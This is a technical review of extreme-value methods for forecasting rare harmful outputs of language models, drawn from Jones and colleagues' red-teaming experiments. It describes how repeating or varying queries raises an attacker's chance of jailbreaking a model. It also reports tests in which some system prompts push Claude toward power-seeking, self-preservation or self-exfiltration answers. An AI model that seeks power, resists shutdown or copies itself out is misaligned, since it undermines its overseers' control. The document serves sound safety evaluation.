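### A few dangerous queries or many slightly risky ones

The same aggregate risk can come from many slightly risky queries, as with model A in the first section, or from a few dangerous ones, as with model B. For 100,000 queries, the aggregate risk is about 63% if every query has a risk of 1 in 100,000, and also if one query has a risk of 63% and the rest have none. Blocking the riskiest query hardly changes the aggregate risk in the first case but reduces it to zero in the second.

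Real distributions lie between these extremes, and the fitted line shows where the risk is concentrated. One-in-10,000 queries are a tenth as common as one-in-1,000 queries, so as a group they add more to the aggregate risk only if each is more than ten times as risky. In the example, $Q(n)$ grows 100-fold between $n = 100$ and 1,000, about 22-fold over the next tenfold increase in $n$, then 8-fold, then 4-fold. Queries with a rarity of about one in 16,000, each with a risk of about 0.003, contribute the most.

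A deployment of a few thousand queries will probably contain no query that rare, so most of its risk comes from the worst few it receives. A deployment of a million contains about 60 queries at or beyond that level, and many slightly less risky ones, so blocking the worst query would barely help. The same happens with any tail if the deployment is large enough, because risk cannot rise above 1. $Q(n)$ therefore eventually grows more slowly than $n$, and no single query can account for most of the total risk.

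### Sending the same query again

So far the model has answered each query once. If a user sends a query with elicitation probability $p$ a total of $k$ times, the chance of at least one harmful output is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If the replies are independent and nobody blocks the user, about 180 attempts at a query with a risk of 0.017 give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A low per-reply risk on the worst query therefore offers little protection against an attacker who knows which query it is.

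An attacker who doesn't know which queries are risky is more likely to get a harmful output by sending many different queries than by repeating one. In the example, 100,000 different queries have a 12% chance of producing at least one harmful output. Sending one randomly chosen query 100,000 times has a chance of a little over 0.5%, because most queries are very unlikely to produce a harmful output even in that many attempts. The expected number of harmful outputs is 0.13 either way, but repeating a single query concentrates them in the rare cases where that query is risky. For the same reason, a developer can't treat a million messages as a million independent queries if many of them are repeats.

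Repetition also changes which part of the risk distribution matters. Suppose an attacker retries each request on a list of harmful requests until it works. The share still unanswered after $k$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^k$ over the list, where $p$ is a request's risk on each attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out this average for models that attempt problems repeatedly. If every request has a risk of 0.05, the unanswered share falls exponentially, to 0.6% after 100 attempts. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the mean is still 0.05, but the unanswered share is about 10% after 100 attempts and 1% after 1,000. It falls only in proportion to $1/k$ because a few requests have risks very close to zero.

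After many attempts, the success rate over the whole list depends on the least risky requests, at the opposite end of the distribution from the tail that Jones and colleagues fit. Feng and colleagues derive the same result for risks that follow a beta distribution, and show that it can reverse a ranking of attacks. An attack that makes simple random changes to a request's text succeeded less often against GPT-4.1-mini than the rival attack ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth. Rankings of models can change too. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B at first answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but more after 1,000 samples per request.

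### Which quantity suits which decision

If one harmful output would be a catastrophe, the developer should look at the aggregate risk, because it doesn't matter whether the output came from a reliably dangerous query or was a rare harmful reply to an ordinary one. The developer can also start from an acceptable risk and calculate how many queries to allow. In the example, a developer who accepts a 1% chance of any harmful output could allow about 7,600 queries. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar approach to monitoring, in which developers update forecasts during deployment to estimate how much longer the risk will stay low.

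The worst-query risk is more informative when the concern is a jailbreak that people can share and reuse. A cautious developer would then plan for the upper end of its range instead of $Q(n)$. The worst-query risk also suits a safety team searching for the most dangerous query on a fixed budget. Jones and colleagues consider a team that can generate 50,000 attack queries with a cheap model or 5,000 with a model that costs ten times as much. The team can compare the forecast of $Q(50{,}000)$ for the cheap model's queries with $Q(5{,}000)$ for the expensive model's queries.

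The behaviour frequency is the fraction of cases that fail reliably. A company whose customers write their own system prompts could multiply this fraction by the number of customers to estimate how many of the resulting products would routinely misbehave.

A routine failure rate, such as the number of rude replies per week, depends only on the mean risk and the query volume, so it can be estimated directly, without a tail forecast, if failures are common enough to count in a random sample of outputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that these direct estimates lose resolution as failures become rare, and cite OpenAI's simulations of deployment as an example.

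Eshra and colleagues measure a quantity close to the behaviour frequency, but they set the threshold on the severity of the reply instead of the probability of failure. One of their severity measures is the length of the reply, since very long replies waste computing power. The model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt has one fixed reply, and they estimate the fraction of prompts whose reply reaches a given length. Their prompts are randomly generated strings of tokens, so they present the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour. Such results are enough to choose the safer of two models on the same prompts, but forecasting incidents requires queries that resemble real use.

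## The assumptions behind the straight line

In the example, every forecast beyond 1,000 queries assumes that the line through the measured scores stays straight. Jones and colleagues support this assumption with the central theorem of extreme value theory and an analogy with the way language models improve during training. The theorem is well established, but it does not by itself guarantee a straight line. Jones and colleagues use the analogy to guess which case of the theorem applies.

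### Three families of maxima

Suppose we draw $n$ independent values from one distribution and keep the largest, $M_n$. As $n$ grows, $M_n$ tends to rise, and its spread may change too. To see whether its distribution settles into a fixed form, statisticians subtract a number $b_n$ and divide by a positive number $a_n$, both of which may depend on $n$. Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko proved that if the distribution of $(M_n - b_n)/a_n$ converges to anything other than a single point, the limit must be, up to a shift and a change of scale,

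$$G_\xi(x) = \exp\left(-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right)$$

wherever $1 + \xi x$ is positive. The *shape parameter* $\xi$ sorts the limits into three families. A positive $\xi$ gives the Fréchet family, the limit for heavy tails such as power laws. A negative $\xi$ gives the Weibull family, the limit for many distributions with a finite upper end, such as the uniform. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-x})$, the Gumbel distribution, which is the limit for exponential, normal and lognormal values among others. Statisticians say that a distribution belongs to the *domain of attraction* of the family its maxima approach. Some distributions belong to none: the maxima of Poisson counts, for instance, have no such limit.

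The straight line comes from the Gumbel case. A Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$ has the survival function

$$S(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right)$$

For a Gumbel distribution, $S(x) = 1 - e^{-\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon = e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$. Far into the tail, $\epsilon$ is small and $1 - e^{-\epsilon}$ is close to $\epsilon$. The two differ by only about half a percent at the 99th percentile. So $\log S(x)$ is close to $-(x-\mu)/\beta$, a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$. If elicitation scores followed a Gumbel distribution exactly, a line starting at the top 1% would therefore describe everything beyond it.

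### Excesses over a threshold

A tester has one set of scores, not a collection of maxima, so a companion result is often more useful. Choose a high threshold $u$ and look at how far the scores above it exceed it. If $u$ is high enough, the excesses approximately follow the *generalised Pareto law*:

$$\mathbf{P}(\psi - u > x \mid \psi > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

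Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ is the same shape parameter as before. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004) note that the excesses approach this law as the threshold rises if and only if the distribution belongs to one of the three domains of attraction. At $\xi = 0$ the right-hand side is $e^{-x/\sigma}$, whose logarithm is again a straight line in $x$.

The shape parameter determines how scores grow beyond the data. Let $q(n)$ be the elicitation score that one query in $n$ reaches, so that $q(n) = -\log(-\log Q(n))$. The formula that de Haan (2012) gives in *Introduction extreme value theory (EVT)* for extending a quantile inside the sample to one outside it becomes

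$$q(n) \approx q(n_0) + \sigma\,\frac{(n/n_0)^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}$$

where $n_0$ is a rarity that the sample reaches. At $\xi = 0$ the last term is $\sigma \log(n/n_0)$, and each tenfold increase in $n$ adds the same amount to the score. With a positive $\xi$ each tenfold increase adds more than the one before. With a negative $\xi$ it adds less, and the score never passes a ceiling of $q(n_0) + \sigma/|\xi|$.

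Small differences in $\xi$ have large effects on the forecast. In the example, the risk is one in a million at $n = 100$ and one in 10,000 at $n = 1{,}000$. Extending these two points to a million queries gives a forecast of 0.065 with $\xi = 0$, about 0.27 with $\xi = 0.1$, and about 0.015 with $\xi = -0.1$. With $\xi = -0.1$, no query, however rare, has a risk above about 0.15.

The elicitation score goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1, so a straight line implies that a large enough deployment will contain queries that produce the behaviour almost every time. However, the score can plausibly have a ceiling for some measures of risk, such as the one based on one exact sentence. If a model always spreads its harmful answers over several wordings, so that no single sentence ever has a probability above 0.3, the score cannot exceed about −0.19. The line in the example passes that level at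 roughly 100 million queries and keeps rising.

### Straight nearby, bent further out

Jones and colleagues argue that the line holds even when the scores don't follow a Gumbel distribution, provided their maxima tend towards one. If a very large set of queries is split into many smaller batches, the highest score in the set is also the highest of the batch maxima. They reason that if each batch maximum is roughly Gumbel, the original scores have the same straight tail as a Gumbel distribution.

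The theorem allows $a_n$ and $b_n$ to change with $n$ in any way that makes the limit hold. For the maximum of $n$ standard normal values, the usual choice, which Ma and Tian (2025) restate, subtracts the location and then multiplies by $\sqrt{2 \log n}$. The spread of the maximum therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is 0.27 for a thousand values, 0.19 for a million and 0.16 for a billion. A straight line requires a constant spread and a location that rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast fixes the slope at its value in the evaluation set, although the theorem allows it to keep changing.

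Schwarzer and Niekum express the Gumbel condition for smooth tails in terms of curvature. If the score $q$ is a function of $y = \log n$, with first and second derivatives $q'$ and $q''$, the condition is that $q''/q'$ goes to zero as $y$ grows. Over any stretch of fixed length in $y$, such as from $n$ to $10n$, the curve then gets closer to a straight line as $n$ increases. But small bends can still add up over a long stretch. A forecaster fixes the starting point at the size of the evaluation set and lengthens the stretch, which is the opposite of the limit in the theorem.

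Normally distributed scores belong to the Gumbel domain, but their plot of $\log S$ against the score keeps getting steeper as the score rises. A normal distribution with mean −3.86 and standard deviation 0.53 passes through both points of the example. Its slope is about −5.0 at one query in 100, −6.3 at one in 1,000, −9.3 at one in a million and −11.6 at one in a billion, while the straight line's slope is −5.68 throughout.

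The line can also bend the opposite way, as it does when scores grow with the *square* of $\log n$. These scores also belong to the Gumbel domain, because their relative curvature, $1/\log n$, shrinks to zero. The table compares the risks under these three tails, which all agree at $n = 100$ and $n = 1{,}000$.

| Deployment queries | $Q(n)$, normal scores | $Q(n)$, straight line | $Q(n)$, scores growing with $(\log n)^2$ |
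|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 | 0.0054 |
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.081 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

The highest forecast is about four times the lowest at 10,000 queries and 16 times the lowest at a million. At a million, the forecasts for the worst query range from failing one time in 45 to failing more than one time in three, and a developer would make different decisions at those two rates. Knowing that the scores belong to the Gumbel domain is therefore not enough to choose between the forecasts.

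Schwarzer and Niekum relate the direction of the bend to the *hazard rate*, the proportional rate at which the number of queries above a score falls as that score rises. The forecast is too high when the hazard rate increases with the score, as for a normal distribution, because scores then grow more slowly than the line predicts, and too low when the hazard rate decreases, as in the upper tail of a lognormal distribution.

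Jones and colleagues compare their method with a baseline that assumes normally distributed scores. They fit that baseline to the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine it. The baseline's larger errors in their tests are evidence against that fit, but they do not rule out a tail that bends like a normal distribution's.

### How slowly the limit arrives

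For normal values, the maximum converges slowly to the Gumbel limit. Hall (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, showed that even with the best choice of $a_n$ and $b_n$, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions of the maximum and the Gumbel limit shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log n$. Hall bounded this gap by $3/\log n$, and Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, lowered the bound to $1/\log n$ by choosing $a_n$ and $b_n$ differently. Squaring the number of values only halves the improved bound, from 0.14 for a thousand values to 0.07 for a million.

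A small distance in this sense does not guarantee an accurate forecast, because it is an absolute difference between probabilities, and the accuracy of a tail forecast depends on their ratio. For example, a Gumbel distribution with the right level and slope at one in 1,000 can approximate the highest of 1,000 normal values. It gives a probability of about 56 in a million that this maximum exceeds the one-in-a-billion level, when the true probability is 1 in a million. By Hall's measure, the gap at that level is only 0.000055, but the forecast is about 56 times the true value. This weakens the argument from batch maxima, because a batch maximum can be close to Gumbel overall while its far tail is not.

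Suppose a developer wants to extend the straight line a thousandfold, with an error no larger than a 10% mistake in the number of deployment queries would cause. If the tail is normal, it curves so much that the evaluation set would need more than $10^{50}$ queries.

Statisticians have also worked out when estimates of quantiles beyond the data become reliable. The standard results limit how fast the tail may bend and require the logarithm of the extrapolation ratio to be small compared with $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of top scores in the fit. For a thousandfold extrapolation the logarithm is 6.9, while $\sqrt{k}$ is only about 3.2 for the ten scores that Jones and colleagues use. The requirement is asymptotic, so it gives no sharp cut-off, but these values are far from the conditions under which the theory supports the estimate. Dekkers and de Haan (1989), in *On the Estimation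 of the Extreme-Value Index and Large Quantile Estimation*, derived a confidence interval for large quantiles from the top values of a sample, but that result is also asymptotic. Jones and colleagues give no interval with their forecasts and list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

### The analogy with training

The theorem leaves open which of the three families applies to elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel choice by comparison with the scaling laws of training. Researchers have found that as developers spend more computation on training a language model, the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation. The loss is the average surprisal the model assigns to real text. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, the argument goes, so the surprisal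 of the riskiest query might fall in the same way:

$$-\log\left(-\log \max_{1 \le i \le n} p(x_i)\right) \approx c \log n + d$$

for some constants $c$ and $d$. If this holds, the scores have a straight tail and their maxima tend towards a Gumbel distribution.

This is circular as a derivation, because the formula already contains the straight line it is meant to explain. Jones and colleagues present it as intuition and call it one possible relationship. Training also differs considerably from sampling queries, because each training step changes the model and builds on the last, while query draws are independent and leave the model unchanged. Nor does keeping the best of $n$ draws by itself make the maximum score grow in proportion to $\log n$. If the scores are normally distributed, the maximum grows roughly with the square root of $\log n$.

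The comparison may even be evidence against a straight line. Researchers often include a floor in the scaling laws they fit to training runs, because text stays partly unpredictable however good the model is. If the surprisal of the riskiest query also had a floor, its risk would have an upper limit, and the scores would flatten out below the line.

The evidence for the line therefore has to come from measured scores. When Jones and colleagues estimated risks by sampling replies, many but not all of the upper quantiles followed the expected pattern. They could check up to 10,000 queries.

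### What else the forecast assumes

The theorem applies to independent values from a single distribution, so even if the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast applies only to queries drawn independently from one distribution.

When test queries are dependent, they provide less evidence about rare risks than their number suggests. Hsing, Hüsler and Reiss (1996) showed in *The Extremes of a Triangular Array of Normal Random Variables* that when neighbouring values in a normal sequence are correlated strongly enough, the extreme values occur in clusters. The same can happen in a test set if its author writes 100 requests and rewords each one ten times. The ten highest scores may then come from two or three requests, but the fit treats them as ten independent observations. Near-copies in deployment instead make $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$ overstate the worst risk among a million messages.

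The evaluation and deployment queries must also come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by randomly splitting one large pool of queries. For the tests of misaligned actions, the pool covered 2,835 combinations of domain, tone, level of detail and use of examples, with 35 system prompts for each, so most prompts in a simulated deployment closely resembled others in the pool. The assumption does not hold when a customer uses the model outside the 21 domains in that pool.

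Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a small difference between the two distributions can cause a large error. Their construction adds a tiny share of much riskier queries to the deployment distribution. In the example, with scores that follow the line exactly, two such queries in every million are enough to raise $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$ from 0.065 to at least 0.37. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is then at most 0.00002. Because this measure is an average, it can be close to zero even when the tails have little in common.

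A bound on the tail is more useful. If queries above any given high risk level are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation distribution, then by Schwarzer and Niekum's argument, the deployment's $Q(n)$ is no higher than the evaluation distribution's $Q(10n)$. For 100,000 queries in the example, the developer would plan for 0.065 instead of 0.017. The developer still has to justify the factor of ten from knowledge of the users, because the evaluation scores contain no information about it.

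The top scores must also lie far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply. The ten highest of 1,000 scores start at about the 99th percentile, but the ten highest of 100 start at about the 90th. In the example with normal scores, a line through the one-in-10 and one-in-100 levels gives a forecast of 0.22 for a million queries, and a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels gives 0.065. The true value is 0.022, so the first forecast is about ten times too high and the second about three times.

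The forecast can also fail because the test lacks a rare, riskier kind of query, as with model B in the first section. The fitted line then describes only the common queries. A mixture of common and rare kinds can still satisfy the extreme value theorem, since its tail may follow a new straight line once the rare kind dominates, but that line starts beyond the range the test covers. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this case and a difference between the two distributions are ends of one continuum, because in both the fit lacks queries that deployment contains.

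Finally, the forecast treats queries as random draws, so it does not account for an attacker who learns from the model's replies. Someone who notices that a certain phrasing weakens a refusal and keeps refining it can find a query in a hundred attempts that random sampling would not produce in a billion. Jones and colleagues test only misuse by attackers who do not adapt, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones. Updating the forecast during deployment would pick up gradual changes in the queries. A model update or a new system prompt also changes $p(x)$ for every query, so the old scores no longer apply.

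### Checks on the tail

A tester can examine some of these assumptions before trusting a forecast. The simplest check is a quantile plot, which shows the top scores against the logarithm of their rarity. If the points curve, the line is suspect. But the ten highest scores of any test span only a tenfold range of rarity, and almost any smooth tail looks straight over so short a range. In the example, the normal tail and the line differ by only about 0.01 in score midway between the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels. The third-highest of 1,000 scores, which falls near that midpoint, varies by about 0.11 from one test to another by chance.

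The tester can also check whether the tail is straight by moving the threshold. If it is, a line through the top 20 or 50 scores should have about the same slope as a line through the top 10. Schwarzer and Niekum note that using more scores reduces the noise but requires the tail to be straight over a wider range. They suggest using this trade-off to diagnose errors in the forecast. Adding scores should improve the forecast when noise is the main problem, and may worsen it when the tail bends or mixes different kinds of query. With 1,000 normally distributed scores that match the example, the slope between the one-in-10 and one-in-100 levels is about a quarter flatter than the slope over the next power of ten. A slope fitted to only ten scores has a random error of about a third, which could easily hide that difference in a single test.

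The shape can be tested directly by fitting a generalised Pareto law and checking whether $\xi$ could be zero. The standard error of the usual estimate is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of scores above the threshold, or 0.3 with ten scores. Distinguishing a $\xi$ of −0.1 from zero with reasonable confidence would take about 400 such scores, which requires an evaluation set of 40,000 queries if the threshold is the 99th percentile. Normally distributed scores behave like a tail with a $\xi$ of about −0.1 near the fitted points, so detecting their departure from a straight line would take roughly that many queries. The generalised Pareto law allows for heavier and lighter tails than a straight line does, but, as Schwarzer and Niekum note, fitting it adds estimation error and still cannot account for a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks.

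Once the model is in use, the developer can score a sample of real queries and compare their upper quantiles with those of the evaluation set. Of these checks, only this one gives evidence about whether the two distributions match. It is limited to quantiles that both samples are large enough to estimate.

None of these checks, however well designed, can certify the tail beyond the data. Any distribution of risk that passes a check can be changed so that one query in 100,000 always draws the harmful output. A test of 1,000 queries then has about a 1% chance of including a changed query. The other 99% of the time, the tester sees the same scores as before and reaches the same verdict, even though $Q(100{,}000)$ in the example has risen from 0.017 to 1.

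## How accurate the forecasts have been

No check on 1,000 scores can guarantee what the tail looks like beyond them, but researchers can test the method on larger sets of queries whose risks they have also measured. Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probability of every query in a large pool. They made forecasts from a small random part of the pool and compared them with the risks in the rest. Their largest deployment sets built without repeating queries had 90,000 queries, 900 times as many as their smallest evaluation sets.

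### The worst query in the misuse tests

The main experiment used the queries about 19 chemical and biological substances and measured risk as the probability that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and the base model behind each (the model before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant). Two of the four models therefore had no training in refusing harmful requests.

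For each model and substance, the researchers divided up to 100,000 queries into as many non-overlapping pairs of evaluation and deployment sets as would fit. The evaluation sets had between 100 and 1,000 queries, and the deployment sets between 10,000 and 90,000. A pool of 100,000 queries fits nine pairs if each has 1,000 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries. It fits only one pair if the deployment set has 50,000 or more, so the results for deployments that large come from a single random split for each model and substance.

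Jones and colleagues measured errors in orders of magnitude. If the forecast is 1 in 1,000 and the actual worst risk is 1 in 100,000, the error is 2. Their straight-line forecast, the Gumbel-tail method, had an average error of 1.7, which is a factor of about 50. The log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores and so treats the surprisals as log-normal, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of more than 200. Averaging their results over the nine deployment sizes shows how much the size of the evaluation set mattered:

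| Evaluation queries | Gumbel-tail error (orders of magnitude) | As a factor | Log-normal error (orders of magnitude) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 105 | 2.4 | 260 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 50 | 2.4 | 250 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 43 | 2.3 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 22 | 2.3 | 210 |

The baseline hardly improved with more data, because adding ordinary queries doesn't correct a normal curve's poor fit in the tail. With only 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the two methods were about equally accurate.

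The typical forecast was closer than the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude suggests. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst risk, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 2,500. A developer with a single forecast and no confidence interval can't tell whether it is fairly close, as most were, or too far off to be useful.

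In their introduction, Jones and colleagues give a higher figure, 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten, but it applies only to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. This was a favourable case, since 900 is close to their largest evaluation set and errors were smallest for deployments of 90,000. Averaged over the evaluation sizes, the error rose slowly from 1.66 orders of magnitude at 10,000 queries to 1.82 at 60,000, then fell to 1.28 at 90,000. It would be strange for forecasts to become more accurate as deployments get larger. One possible explanation is that they had removed every query containing the answer's keyword, so some substances may have had too few queries left for the largest deployments, and the substances that remained may have been easier to forecast. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work includes the 86% figure but not the 72%.

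The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than it seems. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time, often by a larger margin. A perfect forecast of $Q(n)$ would fall below the actual maximum about 63% of the time, so the Gumbel-tail forecasts tended to be too high. The baseline forecasts the expected maximum, and a perfect forecast of that would fall below the actual maximum a little less than half the time, so its forecasts tended to be too low.

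How much an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) matters depends on the forecast. If the forecast for the worst query is 1 in 10,000, an error of that size means the true risk could be 1 in 200 or 1 in 500,000. An attacker who knew the query would need about 600 attempts in the first case, and 1.5 million in the second, for a 95% chance of a harmful reply. If the forecast is one in a trillion, the same error makes no practical difference.

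The size of the error also depends on how small the risks are. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a given error in the elicitation score produces an error in the log-probability roughly proportional to the surprisal. Suppose the forecast score is too high by 0.5. If the true risk is 0.5, the forecast is 0.66, an error of only 0.12 orders of magnitude. If the true risk is one in a billion, the forecast is about 1 in 290,000, an error of 3.5 orders. The probabilities of exact sentences in the misuse tests were mostly tiny, and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. Part of the 1.7 therefore comes from the choice of risk measure, so that figure is not directly comparable with errors from tests with higher risks.

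### Behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the probability of the keyword given the start of the harmful sentence, because whole sentences were generally too improbable to reach a high threshold. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each substance and set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They made a forecast only when an evaluation set of $m$ queries would contain, on average, less than one query above the threshold.

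The Gumbel-tail method's average error fell from 0.84 orders of magnitude (a factor of about seven) with 100 evaluation queries to 0.76 (a factor of about six) with 1,000. The baseline's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude. An error of 4.0 orders would make a behaviour that one query in 10,000 triggers look like one that only one in 100 million triggers. The baseline underestimated risk moderately, but its errors became enormous when Jones and colleagues used it to estimate how rare queries with a given risk are. Its error probably rose with larger evaluation sets because those tests included only rarer behaviours, which lie further out in the tail.

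When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from all 1,000 evaluation sets on a logarithmic scale, the Gumbel-tail error dropped to about 0.38 orders of magnitude. Roughly half of the error in a single forecast therefore came from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set. A developer with only one evaluation set can't reduce this error by averaging.

These errors look small partly because the true frequencies covered a narrow range. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the test included only frequencies below 1 in 1,000, and the lowest non-zero frequency measurable in a pool of 100,000 queries is 1 in 100,000. Always guessing 1 in 10,000 would therefore never be off by more than one order of magnitude. If the true frequencies were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, that guess would be off by half an order on average, which is better than 0.76. It would be worthless for a real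 deployment, where the frequency could be one in a billion, but the test is too narrow to show that the method would do well there.

The fitted tail also gave better forecasts of aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once. Jones and colleagues again used the exact-sentence measure and simulated ten deployments for each setting, with up to 500,000 queries. When forecasting from 1,000 evaluation queries, the Gumbel-tail method had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. Its error grew only from 1.14 orders at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000. However, they drew the deployments repeatedly from the same pool of up to 100,000 queries, so the larger ones contained many repeats and no queries rarer than those in the pool. The results for 200,000 and 500,000 queries are therefore not evidence about a more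 distant tail.

An error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 20. In the earlier example, a developer who accepted a 1% chance of any harmful output could allow about 7,600 queries. If the forecast of the mean risk were off by that much, the right number could be anywhere from about 400 to 150,000.

### Tests with sampled replies

In the smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which measured risk from sampled replies, Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 queries. They wrote two sets of instructions for the model that generated the queries. The second required every query to include the forbidden question itself, which made the model under test harder to jailbreak. They excluded cases where a first round of 100 queries, with ten replies each, already included a query with a risk of 0.5 or more, since a developer would notice those without a forecast.

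The forecasts of the worst risk had an average absolute error of 0.172 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, according to the main text of the paper, but the appendix gives 0.12. Too many queries had a measured risk of zero for the log-normal baseline to work, so Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with the highest risk in the evaluation set. Assuming that deployment would bring nothing worse than that gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3. The fitted tail was clearly more accurate, although sampling noise probably inflated both the forecasts and the maxima they were compared with.

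Forecasts matter most when every evaluation query has a risk below 0.5 but some deployment query has a risk above it. In such cases, the highest evaluation risk was below the highest deployment risk by 0.57 on average, while the forecast had an average error of 0.16. In 75% of these cases, the forecast was above 0.5 and would have warned the developer.

Jones and colleagues do not report how often the forecast exceeded 0.5 when no deployment query did. Without that rate, the 75% is hard to interpret, because a method that always predicted a crossing would score 100%. Suppose a developer checks 100 behaviours, of which 20 will cross 0.5 in deployment, and the forecast correctly warns about 15 of them. If it also gives false warnings for a tenth of the other 80, the developer has 23 warnings, and most are right. If it gives false warnings for half of the 80, the developer has 55 warnings, and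 most are wrong. False warnings are a concern because the method tended to overestimate the worst risk in the other tests.

Forecasts of behaviour frequency had an average error of 0.76 orders of magnitude, about the same as in the keyword tests. Averaging over evaluation sets reduced the error to 0.52.

### Misaligned answers under different system prompts

The tests of misaligned actions did not involve an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and put 107 two-option questions to the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of these questions, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about self-preservation, and 33 about the model copying itself or important information to an outside system. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies that shape how the agency governs. For each question,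 they forecast the model's highest probability of giving the misaligned answer across a larger set of system prompts.

Across all questions, the average absolute error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. If the true probability was 0.80, a typical forecast would be 0.75 or 0.85. Many of these forecasts were easy, though. When a system prompt in the evaluation set already makes the misaligned answer 95% likely, the worst system prompt in deployment will almost certainly make it between 95% and 100% likely, so any sensible forecast will be close.

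Forecasting was harder for questions where no system prompt in the evaluation set raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5. The error on these questions rose to 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline, and the method's reduction in error relative to the baseline shrank from more than half to less than a quarter. This comparison is more relevant to developers, who need a forecast mainly when testing has found no failure. Anthropic's account of the work by Jones and colleagues gives only the figures for all questions.

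A model's answer to a single question may depend more on the question's wording than on the model's general tendency to seek power. Jones and colleagues therefore also drew random groups of ten questions about the same trait. For each system prompt, they calculated the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum of the ten probabilities, and forecast the highest value of each. The two methods performed about equally. The Gumbel-tail method had a larger absolute error than the baseline (0.07 against 0.06) but a smaller error in orders of magnitude (0.10 against 0.14). The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low about 22% of the time and the baseline's about 80%, so a developer who is more worried about missing a danger than about a false alarm would still have reason to prefer the Gumbel-tail method.

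The gap was much wider for behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5, where the average error was 1.05 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method and 4.1 for the baseline. With an error of about one order, a developer who expected one customer in 10,000 to have a system prompt that leads to the misaligned answer might find the real figure was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The Gumbel-tail method's error barely changed with more data, from 1.05 orders with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.03 with 1,000.

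### Choosing a red-teaming model

A forecast can be far from the truth and still lead to the right decision. Jones and colleagues tested this on a red team's choice between two query generators, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. They based the forecasts on 100 to 1,000 measured queries from each model.

Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time. Always choosing the model that was better in most settings would have been right 54% of the time. The nine-point gain is modest, and less certain than the number of settings suggests. Jones and colleagues list evaluation sizes, budgets and price ratios that allow at most 144 combinations, so the 223 settings must also differ in some other way, and many must reuse the same queries.

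Often the two models' worst queries were about equally risky, so choosing the wrong model made little difference. When the true worst risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues do not say how often the simple rule would have been right in those settings, so it is unclear how much of the 79% is due to the forecast. In one example, the forecast correctly favoured Haiku, even though Sonnet's worst query was riskier for the same number of queries and its risk grew faster. Haiku could produce ten times as many queries for the same money, which outweighed the difference in quality.

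Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts in this test were slightly too high, and that the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further. Haiku's forecast always extends to 10 to 100 times as many queries as Sonnet's, so it will tend to be more inflated. A red team that relied on these forecasts would therefore tend to favor Haiku, the cheaper model.

### Forecasts for new paraphrases

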